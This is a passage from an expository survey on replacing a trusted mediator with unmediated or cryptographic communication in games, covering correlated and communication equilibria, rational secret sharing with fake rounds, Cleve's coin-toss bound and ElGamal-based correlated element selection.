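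A mediator, if one is available, can be very simple. In Lehrer and Sorin's *One-Shot Public Mediated Talk* (1997), each player privately sends a random number to a machine. The machine applies a fixed rule to these numbers and makes one public announcement, which each player decodes using their own number. For the Chicken distribution, the numbers 1 to 3 and three possible announcements are enough.

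### Adding private information

When players have private information, the recommendations must also depend on what they report. Forges (1990), in *Universal Mechanisms*, showed that four or more players can still replace the mediator with talk alone. In her construction, a device takes no input from the players and gives each of them a private signal. The players then talk to one another and act. Since the device only draws from a fixed distribution, the players can replace it with Bárány's protocol.

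The game between the Sender and the Receiver shows how signals can do the work of a mediator that listens. In that game, the mediator recommended Y after the report "B", and X or Y on the toss of a coin after "A". Suppose Kim and Lee help again, and the device makes three random choices in advance:

- It tosses the mediator's coin, which comes up X, and tells no one.
- It labels the two states 0 and 1. Here 1 stands for A, and only the Sender learns this.
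- It numbers the actions X, Y and Z. Here they become 2, 3 and 1, and only the Receiver learns this.

Kim and Lee each get a table that combines all three choices. It maps label 0 to action 3 and label 1 to action 2. If the state is A, the Sender publicly announces "1". Kim and Lee each look up 1 and send the Receiver a 2, which the Receiver decodes as X. If the state is B, the Sender announces "0", Kim and Lee each send a 3, and the Receiver decodes it as Y. The Sender does not know how the coin fell, and the Receiver does not know what the labels mean. Each knows only what it would have known with the mediator, so honesty and obedience remain optimal.

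Forges calls the scheme universal because the same conversation works for every game with at least four players and for every equilibrium they might want to reach. Her players talk before and after they learn their types, which is awkward in practice because a firm usually knows its costs before it starts negotiating. Gerardi showed that the players can do all their talking after they learn their types, as long as the payoffs and the probabilities of the types are rational numbers.

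### Probabilities that are not fractions

Bárány's protocol picks from a finite list of equally likely entries, so it can produce only rational probabilities. For example, a pair that takes up two of seven entries has probability 2/7, but no such list can give a pair a probability of 1/√2.

Gerardi avoids this limitation with a public lottery. Two players simultaneously announce numbers between 0 and 1, and everyone adds them and drops the whole-number part. As in the public coin toss, neither player can bias the result. The group uses the result to select one of several rational equilibria, with any probabilities it likes, and then carries out that equilibrium. If all payoffs are rational, every correlated equilibrium is a mixture of rational ones, so the group can implement any of them this way. The method requires players to be able to announce numbers with infinitely many digits.

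The lottery can fail when payoffs are irrational. Suppose the payoff for daring against C in Chicken is 4 + √2 instead of 5. A player who hears C obeys only if each lopsided pair is at least √2 times as likely as (C,C). The best symmetric plan makes each exactly √2 times as likely and pays each player 2 + √2, or about 3.41. This plan is not a mixture of other correlated equilibria, so no lottery over equilibria with rational probabilities can produce it. The practical loss is small, because the players can get as close to 2 + √2 as they like by choosing rational probabilities that make the lopsided pairs slightly more likely.

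*Achieving Irrational Correlated Equilibria without Mediator* (Wang, 2025) proposes a mechanism for five or more players that is meant to cover every irrational equilibrium. Players 1, 2 and 3 split the desired distribution into rational ones, which need not be equilibria themselves. They give players 4 and 5 coded tables of recommendations, and give each recipient of a recommendation the keys to decode it. All the players then contribute to a random draw that only players 4 and 5 see. These two look up the result in their tables and forward the coded recommendations.

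One liar can falsify several copies of a recommendation, which undermines Wang's argument that a single mistake does no harm because each player receives at least three copies. Player 4 is not allowed to hold the tables for its own recommendation, so all three of its copies come from player 5. If player 5 looks up the wrong entry in all three tables, player 4 receives three matching copies of what may be the wrong action. If players 1 and 4 want to choose the same side of a coin and player 5 profits when they fail, player 5 gains by doing this, so following the mechanism is not an equilibrium. Players 1, 2 and 3 each receive two copies from player 4 and two from player 5, so a single liar can leave them with a tie.

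Wang's case against Gerardi's lottery is also weak. Wang objects that players learn which rational equilibrium the lottery selected, which changes their expected payoffs. This does not matter for implementation, because the overall distribution of actions is correct and obeying is optimal in whichever equilibrium is selected. Wang also rejects shuffles of infinite lists as impractical, yet Wang's own mechanism has players send one another random real numbers. Gerardi left open whether players can implement equilibria that are not mixtures of rational ones, and Wang's mechanism does not settle the question.

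### Staying optimal after a deviation

Bárány and Forges used Nash equilibrium, which does not require that players be willing to carry out a punishment when the time comes. Gerardi credits Elchanan Ben-Porath with finding two resulting weaknesses in Bárány's protocol. Holding a liar to its minmax payoff may hurt the punishers, who would then rather do something else. Also, a player who receives two conflicting messages may prefer not to report the conflict.

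A sequential equilibrium rules out both problems. It requires all players to act optimally at every point given their beliefs about what has happened, even after someone has deviated. Those beliefs must be the limit of the beliefs players would hold if everyone made random mistakes, as the probability of a mistake shrinks to zero. In Ben-Porath's protocol for three or more players, the players punish a liar by switching to an equilibrium that is worse for everyone, but some games have no such equilibrium.

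Gerardi's protocol needs no punishment because a single liar cannot change the outcome. Three players send each message to a fourth, who follows the majority. Players can speak their messages aloud, since no one needs to check a record later. Following the majority is optimal only if the recipient believes that only one sender has lied, not two, so Gerardi constructs beliefs in which two simultaneous lies are far less likely than one.

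This takes five players, because with four, a message from three players to the fourth is known to everyone. Bárány's design would fail even with five, because its outcome depends on only two secrets, the shuffle and the starting number. If three of the five players knew each secret, at least one player would know both. Gerardi therefore makes the outcome depend on four secrets, so that at least three players can know each one without any player knowing all four.

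For games with private information, Gerardi combines this scheme with Forges's mechanism. The result covers every communication equilibrium if payoffs and probabilities are rational numbers and every combination of types can occur. The last condition matters because a mediator can otherwise rely on an empty threat. In one of Gerardi's examples, player 2 expects a payoff of 1/2 from truthfully reporting type 1. Claiming to be type 2 yields 2 or −1 with equal probability, which is no better on average. Player 2 gets the −1 when the mediator tells player 1 to take an action that gives both players −1. But player 1 then knows from its own type that the report is false, and it can get 1 by disobeying. Player 2 would also get 1, so lying would be worth 3/2 on average. If players must act optimally even after a lie, not even a mediator can sustain this plan.

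### Four players and paranoid beliefs

Ivan Geffner and Joseph Halpern reduced the number of players needed to four. Their paper *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* proves that n players can replace the mediator in a sequential equilibrium that withstands coalitions of up to k players whenever n > 3k, so four players are enough when k = 1. A separate proof shows that three are not enough in general.

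The protocol is a version of BGW, so it already works as long as no more than k players deviate. The difficulty is what a player does after noticing that something has gone wrong. Suppose four players each choose a number from 1 to 4, and everyone gets 0 if at least three of the numbers are different and 1 otherwise. The mediator assigns the four numbers in random order, and no player can gain by changing its own. But suppose a player receives a garbled message and suspects that two of the others have been misled into choosing the same number. If it can guess that number, it gains by choosing it too.

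Geffner and Halpern deal with this by giving players what they call paranoid beliefs. A player who receives a false message believes that the others are lying only to it, while telling one another the truth, and that they chose their lies at random, so the lies contain no information. Because the protocol tolerates one faulty participant, the player expects the other three to finish the computation correctly whatever it does. It sees no way to influence their actions or learn anything useful, so it has no reason to deviate. Members of a larger coalition reason in the same way about everyone outside it.

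It remains to show that small random mistakes could lead to such beliefs. Geffner and Halpern make early lies much rarer than late ones. If all lies were equally rare, a player who received three strange messages might find it more likely that one earlier lie between two other players had caused all three than that three players had lied to it separately. With four players, the probability of a lie in round r can be (1/m)^(1/8ʳ), where m grows without limit. A single lie in round 1 then has probability (1/m)^(1/8). Three lies to the same player in every later round have a combined probability of at least (1/m)^(3/56), which is far larger when m is large. So however many false messages a player receives, it is more likely that the others lied only to that player than that they lied to each other earlier.

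Sequential equilibrium requires only that some pattern of mistakes, realistic or not, supports the players' beliefs. A player who thinks early computer faults are as common as late ones may reasonably conclude that the others are confused too, and may then want to deviate in the number game.

Laclau and colleagues also need only four players, and the beliefs they require are more natural, since a player who finds evidence of cheating assumes there is one cheater. Their players run eleven versions of Bárány's protocol at the same time. In the main version, everyone talks to everyone. In six others, one for each pair, the two members of the pair never talk directly, and the other two players relay their messages in encrypted halves. In the last four, one for each player, that player sends nothing.

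In the main version, the recipient gets only one copy of each message, so any message could have come from an honest sender. The second player who knows the message instead sends a random permutation to both the sender and the recipient. The group can detect lies only at the end, when all three announce the permutation combined with the message and the group checks that the results match. The players use the main version if it passes this check, and otherwise the first of the six pair versions that passes.

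If all seven versions fail, the players report every message they sent and received in them, and the cheat is supposed to confess. If it lies again, the others can still identify it from the reports. Honest players never contradict one another, and the cheat cannot have contradicted only one of them, because it also corrupted the version in which those two never talked directly. The group then uses the version in which the cheat sent nothing. The cheat's expected payoff is the same as if it had behaved, and nobody has to carry out a threat.

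The September 2024 working paper proves this for perfect Bayesian equilibrium in games without private information, when the probabilities are rational numbers. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium puts weaker conditions on beliefs than sequential equilibrium does. The paper states without proof that the result extends to sequential equilibrium and to games with private information. Geffner and Halpern's theorem covers both of these cases.

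## Releasing the result when a player may stop early

If there are too few honest players to recover the mediator's message on their own, the player who learns the result first may no longer need the others and can quit, leaving them uninformed.

In Chicken, the threat to dare is enough to prevent this. Dodis and Rabin show that a similar threat works against a single deviator in any game without private information. Obeying a recommendation is a best reply to what the others are likely to play, so it gives a player at least their minmax payoff.

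A player who wants information is harder to deter. *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* (2019) gives the example of heirs who each hold a share of the location of a hidden pot of gold. Once one heir knows the location, the others can't make them forget it, so a threat has to work before anyone learns the secret.

### Cleve's theorem on coin tosses

Richard Cleve's 1986 paper *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips when Half the Processors Are Faulty* showed that the problem arises even when the result is a single fair coin toss. Suppose Ann and Bob toss a coin over r rounds, taking turns to send one message each per round. If one of them quits, the other must still output a bit. Cleve proved that one of them can always bias the other's bit by an amount at least proportional to 1/r, even if both have limited computing power and use cryptography.

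The proof tracks each player's backup bit, the bit that the player would output if the other quit at that moment. A backup bit changes only when its owner receives a message. Before the first message, the two bits are independent, so they agree half the time if both are fair. If Ann's were not fair, Bob could bias the result by quitting at once. After the last message, the two bits always agree. The protocol has 2r messages, so at least one of them must raise the probability of agreement by 1/(4r) or more.

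Suppose Bob sends that message. His own backup bit stays the same, and he knows it before sending. The bits agree if both are 1 or both are 0, so one of these cases, say both 1, becomes at least 1/(8r) more likely. Bob can then cheat in two ways:

- He can send the message and then quit, which leaves Ann with her new backup bit.
- He can do this only if his own bit is 0, and quit without sending the message if his bit is 1.

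Ann's probability of outputting 1 is at least 1/(8r) lower under the second plan than under the first, so it must differ from 1/2 by at least 1/(16r) under at least one of the plans.

Adding rounds reduces the bias, but no fixed number of rounds removes it. The result extends to larger groups in which half the players may be malicious, because Ann and Bob could each simulate half the group. The theorem doesn't apply to the public coin toss described earlier, because both players name their numbers at the same time.

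The cheating player in Cleve's result wants only to bias the bit and loses nothing by quitting. Kol and Naor (2008), in *Games For Exchanging Information*, point out that a player who wants to learn a secret risks losing it by quitting, because the others can stop before revealing it. Fairness may therefore be possible against self-interested players even though it is impossible against malicious ones.

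### Why nobody sends a share

Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, studied players who primarily want to learn a secret and secondarily want as few others as possible to learn it. A dealer has given each of n players a share of the secret, and any m shares are enough to recover it. The players are supposed to announce their shares simultaneously.

If recovering the secret takes all n shares, a player who stays silent while the others announce theirs learns the secret alone, so everyone announcing is not an equilibrium. If only m < n shares are needed, everyone announcing is a Nash equilibrium, because everyone still learns the secret if one player stays silent. But silence is never worse for a player than announcing, and it is better when exactly m − 1 others announce, so silence weakly dominates announcing.

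Adding rounds does not help if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to reveal anything in that round, since nobody can be punished afterwards. The round before it is then effectively the last, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. Halpern and Teague turned this backward induction into a proof by repeatedly deleting weakly dominated strategies. They noted that all the standard protocols for secure computation had a known maximum length.

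The proof is only as convincing as the deletion procedure, which Kol and Naor criticise because some bad strategies survive it. For example, in a game with no last round, the strategy of announcing one's share once and then staying silent forever survives, although a player would rather stay silent from the start if there were even a small chance that the others would do the same.

### Fake rounds and a real one at a random time

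The solution is to hide which round is last. Halpern and Teague gave the first protocol of this kind. Gordon and Katz found simpler ones in 2006, as did Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern. Dodis and Rabin describe the design these simpler protocols share.

The payoffs in Abraham and colleagues' later paper on lower bounds show how it works. Three players try to match a secret bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, by each playing 0 or 1. If all three are right, each gets 1. If only some are right, those players get 2. Anyone who is wrong gets −3. In the simplest version, an honest dealer stays on hand and runs each round as follows:

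1. The dealer secretly makes the round real with probability p and fake otherwise. The number to be shared is the secret bit in a real round and 2 in a fake one.
2. The dealer picks three random pieces that add up to this number modulo 3, and gives one to each player. If the secret is 1, the pieces in a real round might be 2, 0 and 2. Any two pieces reveal nothing about the total.
3. The players announce their pieces simultaneously.
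4. If a piece is missing or false, the other players stop for good and play 0. Otherwise, everyone adds up the pieces. A total of 0 or 1 is the secret, and everyone plays it. A total of 2 means that the round was fake, and the dealer starts another.

The pieces carry tags like those described earlier, so a player who announces a false piece will almost certainly be caught. A player may still be tempted to withhold its piece. If it does so in a real round, it learns the secret from the other two pieces, while the others do not. In a fake round, it learns nothing and has to guess. The others play 0 in both cases. The table shows the cheater's payoffs.

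| | Secret is 0 | Secret is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real round, plays the secret** | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| **Fake round, guesses 1** | −3 | 2 | −0.5 |
| **Fake round, guesses 0** | 1 | −3 | −1 |

Withholding therefore gives an expected payoff of at most 1.5p − 0.5(1 − p) = 2p − 0.5, where p is the chance that a round is real. An honest player gets 1 however many fake rounds come first. A player gains nothing by withholding if 2p − 0.5 ≤ 1, so p can be as high as 3/4. With p = 1/2, a player who withholds expects at most 0.5, and the protocol takes two rounds on average.

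The chance that the next round is real must stay low however long the protocol has run. Suppose instead that the dealer allowed exactly ten rounds and picked the real one at random. If the first nine were fake, everyone would know that the tenth was real, and a player who withheld then would get 1.5. A player who withheld only in round 10 would get 1.05 on average instead of 1.

The players can also do without the dealer after receiving their initial shares. They carry out the first two steps of each round with a secure computation, and each receives only its own piece. This computation does not have to be fair, because a player who aborts it has not yet learned the secret, and the others respond by playing 0.

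In a first version of Halpern and Teague's own protocol, each of three players tosses a coin that shows 1 with probability α, and sends its share if it gets a 1. This fails when exactly two players get a 1, because the third then receives both of their shares and is the only one to learn the secret. To prevent this, the players first compute the parity of the three coins without revealing them. A player sends its share only if its own coin is 1 and the number of ones is odd, so either all three players send or at most one does.

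A player who is due to send does not know which case it is in. With the payoffs above, it has no reason to withhold if the chance that all three are sending is at most 3/4, which requires α to be at most about 0.63. All three coins then show 1 in about a quarter of attempts, so the protocol takes about four attempts on average, compared with 4/3 rounds for the simpler design at p = 3/4. Halpern and Teague concluded that two players could not share a secret in this way, but Gordon and Katz showed that they can if the dealer may hand out shares of fake secrets.

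### No three-player protocol with a fixed maximum length

Abraham and colleagues proved that an unlimited number of rounds is sometimes necessary, even if the players can punish a cheater. Their proof needs only Nash equilibrium, so it avoids the dispute over deleting strategies.

The payoffs are the same as before. Each player now holds one point on a random line whose value at zero is the secret bit, as in Shamir's scheme with t = 1. A mediator collects the three points and sends everyone the secret if the points lie on one line, and 0 otherwise. Reporting the true point is an equilibrium, because a player who reports a false one makes the mediator send everyone 0 and then has an expected payoff of at most −0.5.

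Suppose that a cheap-talk protocol gives the same result and always ends within a fixed number of rounds. By the end, all the players must know the secret, because they all play it. So there is a first round, b, after which everyone is certain to know it. Before round b, at least one player, say player 1, may still consider both values of the secret possible.

In the simplest protocol, everyone announces their point in a single round. Suppose the arithmetic is modulo 11 and player 1 holds the value 3. If the line is 3x, the secret is 0 and the three values are 3, 6 and 9. If the line is 1 + 2x, the secret is 1 and the values are 3, 5 and 7. Player 1 hears 6 from player 2 and 7 from player 3. Combined with player 1's own 3, the 6 gives a secret of 0 and the 7 gives a secret of 1, so someone has lied, but player 1 cannot tell who.

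- If player 1 would sometimes play 1 after hearing this, player 3 can gain by announcing 7 when its true value is 9. The secret is then 0, and player 1 sometimes gets it wrong.
- If player 1 would always play 0, player 2 can gain by announcing 6 when its true value is 5. The secret is then 1, and player 1 gets it wrong.

The liar takes no risk, because the others' honest announcements arrive in the same round and reveal the secret. It always gets at least 1, and gets 2 whenever player 1 is wrong.

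In a longer protocol, the liar behaves honestly until round b. From then on, it sends the messages it would have sent with a different point and a different conversation so far. Its lie cannot affect the messages it receives in round b, so it still learns the secret. With some probability, player 1 faces the same dilemma as in the one-round case. Punishing the liar afterwards doesn't help, since it already knows what to play. The protocol with fake rounds avoids this problem because there is no round by which everyone is certain to know the secret.

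With four players, BGW can finish in a fixed number of rounds because the honest players can correct a single lie. The theorem rules out only exact equilibria. Suppose three players use fake rounds with p = 1/2 but agree that round 20 will be real if they reach it. A player gains 0.5 by withholding in that round, but the players reach it only once in about 524,000 runs, so the expected gain is less than a millionth. The agreement is an epsilon-implementation, although players who reason backwards from round 20 may refuse to cooperate.

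### Ben-Porath's theorem and its correction

The impossibility result exposed an error in a well-known paper, *Cheap Talk in Games with Incomplete Information* (Ben-Porath, 2003). The paper considers three or more players who can send private messages and make public announcements. Its theorem states that they can implement any communication equilibrium with rational probabilities in a sequential equilibrium if the underlying game has a Nash equilibrium that is worse for every type of every player and can serve as the punishment.

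The secret-bit game meets this condition. Without communication, each player is right half the time and gets at most −0.5 on average, so every Nash equilibrium gives each player less than the payoff of 1 they get with the mediator. But Ben-Porath's protocol had a fixed maximum length, and Abraham and colleagues showed that no protocol with a fixed maximum length can work in this game.

Ben-Porath assumed that every combination of types can occur, whereas the three points in this game always lie on one line. The proof still works if the game is changed so that other combinations occur with a small probability and give everyone a payoff of 1 whatever they play, because the liar loses nothing in those cases and still gains in the others.

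Ben-Porath has since issued a correction, which he lists among his working papers. Abraham and colleagues conclude that his theorem is right even though the original protocol was not. They show that three players with a punishment can replace the mediator with a protocol of random length whose expected number of rounds does not depend on the payoffs. This result is for Nash equilibrium, however, so it does not establish the sequential equilibrium in Ben-Porath's theorem. They also find similar problems in Yuval Heller's 2005 extension of the theorem to larger coalitions, although Heller's protocol has no fixed maximum length.

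### Unknown payoffs, broken codes and late messages

To choose p, the protocol's designer needs to know how much each player would gain from being the only one to learn the result. Halpern and Teague acknowledge this but think a rough estimate is enough in practice, because any sufficiently small p will work.

A wrong estimate of the players' payoffs can make the protocol fail. Suppose a player who is right while another is wrong gets u instead of 2. Withholding is then worth (u − 3)/2 + 2p, so a player gains nothing by cheating if p is at most (5 − u)/4. If u is 4, the limit falls from 3/4 to 1/4, and a protocol with p = 1/2 would give a cheater 1.5 instead of 0.5. If u is 5 or more, no p works, because a player could do at least as well by provoking the punishment and guessing 1 as by following the protocol. Deposits that players forfeit by quitting can make cheating less attractive.

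Asharov and Lindell (2011), in *Utility dependence in correct and fair rational secret sharing*, proved that no protocol can avoid this dependence on the payoffs in the basic setting. Protocols can avoid it under somewhat different assumptions about what the players want. According to Dodis and Rabin, the players also need no information about one another's payoffs if coalitions contain fewer than a third of them. For coalitions of up to half, the expected number of rounds doesn't depend on the payoffs, but the players still need to know one number derived from them.

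Kol and Naor's main concern was instead that someone with enough time could break the encryption used in the secure computation that replaces the dealer. In *Cryptography and Game Theory: Designing Protocols for Exchanging Information* (2008), they imagine a player who appears to follow the protocol but tests one possible key in every round. If there are K keys, the player is sure to have found the right one by round K. That round is effectively the last, and backward induction applies again.

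To avoid encryption, Kol and Naor have the dealer give each of two players a list of possible secrets, with one list a longer version of the other. In each round, both players announce their next entry, and the first entry that only one of them can announce is the real secret. Neither knows whose list is longer until one runs out. The player with the shorter list might then bluff with a made-up entry, so the dealer also divides each round into a random number of stages, and players may speak only in the last stage. The player whose list has run out does not know when that stage will come, while the other player knows when to speak but does not know that this is the real round.

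This scheme is an exact equilibrium, but it needs shares with no maximum length. Kol and Naor proved that two players cannot achieve an exact equilibrium with a finite set of possible shares. The dealer must still know the payoffs to set the probabilities that determine the lengths of the lists. Their second solution keeps the encryption but uses keys in the fake rounds that destroy the message, so no amount of computing can recover anything from those rounds.

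The objection's weight depends on how seriously one takes backward induction from events that will practically never happen. With 128-bit keys and p = 1/2, the event is a run of about 10³⁸ fake rounds in a row. *Efficient Rational Secret Sharing in Standard Communication Networks* (Fuchsbauer, Katz and Naccache, 2010) accepts equilibria that hold only for players with limited computing power, as is usual in cryptography.

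They also remove a more practical limitation of the earlier protocols, which require players to announce their pieces at exactly the same moment. In those protocols, a player who heard the others first would know whether the round was real, and would withhold its own piece only if it was. In Fuchsbauer and colleagues' protocol, a fake round produces a random value that could be the secret. Players find out whether a round was real only in the next round, and if it was, everyone already has the secret. The protocol also works when messages arrive with unpredictable delays, which Halpern and Teague had believed to be impossible.

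Without simultaneous announcements, however, a player can quit early and leave the others with a fake value that they mistake for the secret. This appeals to a player who would rather mislead the others than learn the secret. Asharov and Lindell showed that no protocol without simultaneous announcements can rule out this attack unless the protocol's designer knows how much the attacker would gain.

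## Two players who replace the mediator with cryptography

With unencrypted talk alone, two players can reach only mixtures of Nash equilibria. Encryption can hide from each player what the conversation implies about the other's action, and Dodis and colleagues use it to replace the mediator in two-player games without private information.

Their result needs a slightly weaker notion of equilibrium, because a lucky player can always guess a secret key. In a computational Nash equilibrium, both strategies must be efficient, meaning that a computer with access to random numbers can carry them out in a time that grows at most polynomially with a security parameter k, such as the key length. If σ₁ and σ₂ are the two strategies, then for every efficient alternative σ₁′,

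u₁(σ₁′, σ₂) ≤ u₁(σ₁, σ₂) + negl(k),

and likewise for player 2. The last term is negligible, meaning that it eventually shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² or any other fixed power. Trying all 2ᵏ keys would reveal everything, but it is not an efficient strategy. The result is an epsilon-implementation in which only efficient deviations count and longer keys make epsilon negligible.

### Drawing from an encrypted list

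Dodis and colleagues call the mediator's task correlated element selection. Both players know a list of pairs and want to pick one at random so that the first player learns only the pair's first element and the second player learns only its second. For Chicken, the list is (C,C), (C,D) and (D,C).

Row creates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt, and a secret key, which only Row can use to decrypt. The encryption must be random, so that the same action produces a different ciphertext each time. Column must also be able to re-randomise a ciphertext, which means turning it into a fresh encryption of the same action without knowing the action.

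1. Row shuffles the list, say into (D,C), (C,C), (C,D), encrypts all six actions separately and sends them to Column. The four Cs look unrelated, so Column cannot tell which entry is which.
2. Column picks an entry, say the third. It re-randomises the first half so that Row will not recognise it, masks the second half with a random number, and sends both back.
3. Row decrypts both halves. The first is its own recommendation, C. The second is a masked value, which Row returns to Column.
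4. Column removes the mask and reads its own recommendation, D.

Row shuffled the entries but doesn't know which one Column picked, and Column doesn't know what Row put in that position. The draw is uniformly random if either of them chose at random.

The ElGamal encryption scheme makes these steps possible. Suppose the arithmetic is modulo 11, Row's secret key is 2, and its public key consists of 3 and 3² = 9. The number 4 stands for C and 5 for D. To encrypt an action m, Row picks a random exponent r and sends the two numbers 3ʳ and 9ʳm. With r = 1, Row's C becomes (3, 3). Column re-randomises it by multiplying the two numbers by 3ˢ and 9ˢ for a random s. With s = 3, this gives (4, 9). Row decrypts by dividing the second number by the square of the first. Here, 9 divided by 16 is 4 modulo 11, which stands for C.

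With r = 2, Column's D encrypts to (9, 9). Column re-randomises it with s = 1 and multiplies the second number by a random mask, say 3, which gives (5, 1). Row decrypts this to 4. That is also the code for C, but Row learns nothing from it, because the mask was equally likely to be any of five numbers. Column divides 4 by 3 and gets 5, which stands for D. Anyone could find a key this small by trial and error, so real keys use primes hundreds of digits long.

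The protocol protects Column's action more strongly than Row's. What Row sees gives it no information about Column's action beyond what Row's own recommendation implies, even if Row has unlimited computing power. But only the encryption hides Row's action from Column, who could decrypt the whole list given unlimited time.

### Proving that each step is honest

These steps are enough if both players follow them. But Row could encrypt (D,C) three times and always get 5. Column could send back its own encryption of C instead of an entry from the list, and then dare. Each player therefore has to prove in zero knowledge that it followed the steps. Row proves that its list is a shuffle of the agreed one, Column proves that it returned a re-randomised entry from that list, and Row proves that it decrypted the masked value correctly.

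Dodis and colleagues adapt the first proof from mix networks, which shuffle encrypted messages to hide who sent them. Row shuffles and re-randomises its encrypted list again and sends Column this second version. Column then tosses a coin. On heads, Row reveals how it got from the first encrypted list to the second. On tails, it reveals how the second list comes from the agreed list of pairs. Neither answer alone reveals the original shuffle. If the first list is false, Row can give at most one of the two answers, so Column catches Row at least half the time. After 20 repetitions, Row's chance of escaping detection is less than one in a million. The players can run the repetitions side by side, and the whole protocol takes only five messages.

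A shortcut replaces the last proof. Row reveals Column's half of every entry, in shuffled order, along with the random numbers it used to encrypt them. Column checks the entry it picked and no longer needs a mask. In the example, Column sees C, C, D, but it already knew that the list contained two Cs and one D. If it picked the first entry, it still cannot tell whether Row's half is C or D.

### Why cheating does not pay

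If Column catches Row cheating or Row quits, Column holds Row to its minmax payoff, and Row does the same to Column. For Row, this payoff is

v₁ = min over s₂ of max over a₁ of u₁(a₁, s₂),

where s₂ is any mixture of Column's actions. The threat deters cheating because v₁ is never more than Row expects from obeying a recommendation. Suppose Row hears a, and let q be the probabilities of Column's actions given that recommendation. In a correlated equilibrium, a is a best reply to q, so obeying pays max over b of u₁(b, q). Column could have chosen q as its punishment, and v₁ is the lowest maximum over all the mixtures that Column could choose. Obeying therefore pays at least v₁.

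The inequality holds after every recommendation, not just on average. This matters because Row may already know its recommendation when it decides whether to cheat.

In Chicken, if Column dares with probability q, Row's expected payoff is 4 − 3q from C and 5 − 5q from D. Both fall as q rises, so Column punishes Row most harshly by daring for certain, which limits Row to a payoff of 1.

If Row encrypts a false list and escapes detection with probability ε, Row's expected payoff is at most 5ε + (1 − ε). This exceeds the 3 1/3 from following the protocol only if ε is more than 7/12. A single coin toss in the list proof keeps ε at or below 1/2, so it would be enough to deter this cheat. Dodis and colleagues suggest that knowing the players' incentives might make some proofs unnecessary in certain games, but leave finding interesting examples as an open problem.

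A player might also follow every step and try to extract extra information from the messages. The protocol's security rules out any noticeable gain from this. If an efficient player could earn noticeably more with the protocol than with a mediator who lets players quit, the player's payoffs could be used to tell the protocol from the mediator, and security means that no efficient test can do that. The argument establishes only a Nash equilibrium, so the threat need not be believable.

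### Unequal probabilities

To make some pairs more likely than others, the players can repeat the more likely pairs in the list, as in Bárány's protocol. But if one pair has a probability of one in a million, the list needs a million entries, even though writing down the probability takes only about 20 bits. Vanessa Teague proposed a better protocol in 2004, but Atallah, Blanton and colleagues point out in *Efficient Correlated Action Selection* (2007) that the work it requires can still grow exponentially with the number of bits.

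Their own protocol encrypts each pair only once, along with a weight. Suppose (D,C) has weight 5, (C,C) has weight 1 and (C,D) has weight 2. Row and Column each shuffle the encrypted entries, so neither knows their order. If the entries end up in the order just given, the running totals are 5, 6 and 8. Column can compute these totals without reading them, because multiplying ciphertexts in this scheme adds the encrypted numbers. The players then split each total into two random shares.

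Both players contribute random bits to a number r from 0 to 7 that neither knows. They find the first total greater than r by binary search, using a secure comparison at each step. If r is 6, the search ends at the third entry, which is (C,D). Both players learn the position, but it does not reveal the pair, because after two shuffles every pair is equally likely in any position. They then decrypt their halves much as before.

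For m pairs and ℓ-bit probabilities, the work required by Atallah and colleagues' approach grows in proportion to m + ℓ log m when players are semi-honest, compared with the larger of m and 2^ℓ for Teague's protocol. When players may cheat, it grows in proportion to mℓ, which is exponentially better than Teague's worst case but asymptotically no better than general-purpose secure computation. For equal probabilities, Atallah and colleagues still recommend the protocol from 2000.

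Economists also tried to replace the mediator by relying on the players' limited computing power. In *Computational Complexity and Communication*, Urbano and Vila (2002) claimed that two players can reach every correlated equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs because profitable deviations are too hard to compute. Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen (2013) write in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk* that this approach is flawed, as Teague (2008) showed in *Problems With Coordination in Two-Player Games*. The theorem of Dodis and colleagues does not rely on Urbano and Vila's construction.

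### Which hard problems the players need

All these protocols assume that certain problems are too hard to solve in practice. Hubáček and colleagues found that how strong these assumptions must be depends on which payoffs the players want.

The players need one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, to reach every mixture of Nash equilibria. If they could name numbers at the same moment, they could toss a public coin without cryptography. But Hubáček and colleagues assume that players take turns to speak, so the second player could choose its number after hearing the first player's. A one-way function lets Row commit to a number without revealing it. Column then names its own number, and Row reveals the committed one. If Row refuses, it loses the toss. Cleve's theorem does not prevent this, because quitting biases the toss only against the player who quits.

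Hubáček and colleagues use a variant of Chicken to prove that one-way functions are necessary. If exactly one player dares, that player gets 4 and the other gets 0. Both get 1 if neither dares, and 0 if both do. A fair coin toss between the two outcomes where exactly one player dares gives each player 2 on average. Suppose two players achieve this by talking, but Row has an efficient way to make Column not dare more than half the time. Row could then dare and get more than 2 on average, so the players were not in equilibrium. Any protocol that works must therefore provide a coin toss that neither player can bias in its own favour, and Impagliazzo and Luby proved in 1989 that such a toss implies one-way functions. In *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols*, Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen (2010) gave a protocol for mixtures of Nash equilibria that needs only one-way functions.

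The players need oblivious transfer to reach all correlated equilibria. In the version that Hubáček and colleagues use, a sender has a random bit, and a receiver gets either the bit or a blank with equal probability, without the sender finding out which. This is equivalent to the version in which the receiver chooses one of two values, and it is enough to build any secure two-party computation, including the mediator's draw.

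The need for oblivious transfer already arises in Chicken. Hubáček and colleagues use slightly different payoffs, but their argument also works for the ones here. Suppose a protocol gives each player an expected payoff of 3 1/3. Because the players' expected payoffs are equal, the two lopsided pairs are equally likely. Let α be the probability of each lopsided pair and β the probability of (C,C).

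- Each player's payoff is 6α + 4β. Since β is at most 1 − 2α, this is at most 4 − 2α, so α can be at most 1/3.
- With α at most 1/3, a payoff of 3 1/3 requires β to be at least 1/3.
- A player who hears C obeys only if 4β + α ≥ 5β, so β is at most α.

Both probabilities must therefore be 1/3, as in the mediator's draw. A player who hears C is then indifferent between C and daring. If the conversation gave Row, after hearing C, even a slight clue about whether Column had also heard C, Row could gain by daring when that seemed more likely. In an equilibrium with these payoffs, the conversation therefore cannot leak any useful information beyond the recommendations.

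Such private draws are enough for oblivious transfer. Row and Column make two draws and keep them only if Row hears C in one and D in the other. Row's bit is 0 if the C came first and 1 if the D did. In the draw where Row heard D, Column must have heard C. In the other, Column heard C or D with equal probability. If Column heard a D, it knows that Row heard C in that draw, so it learns the bit. If Column heard C twice, both orders are equally likely and it learns nothing about the bit. Row cannot tell whether Column learned the bit.

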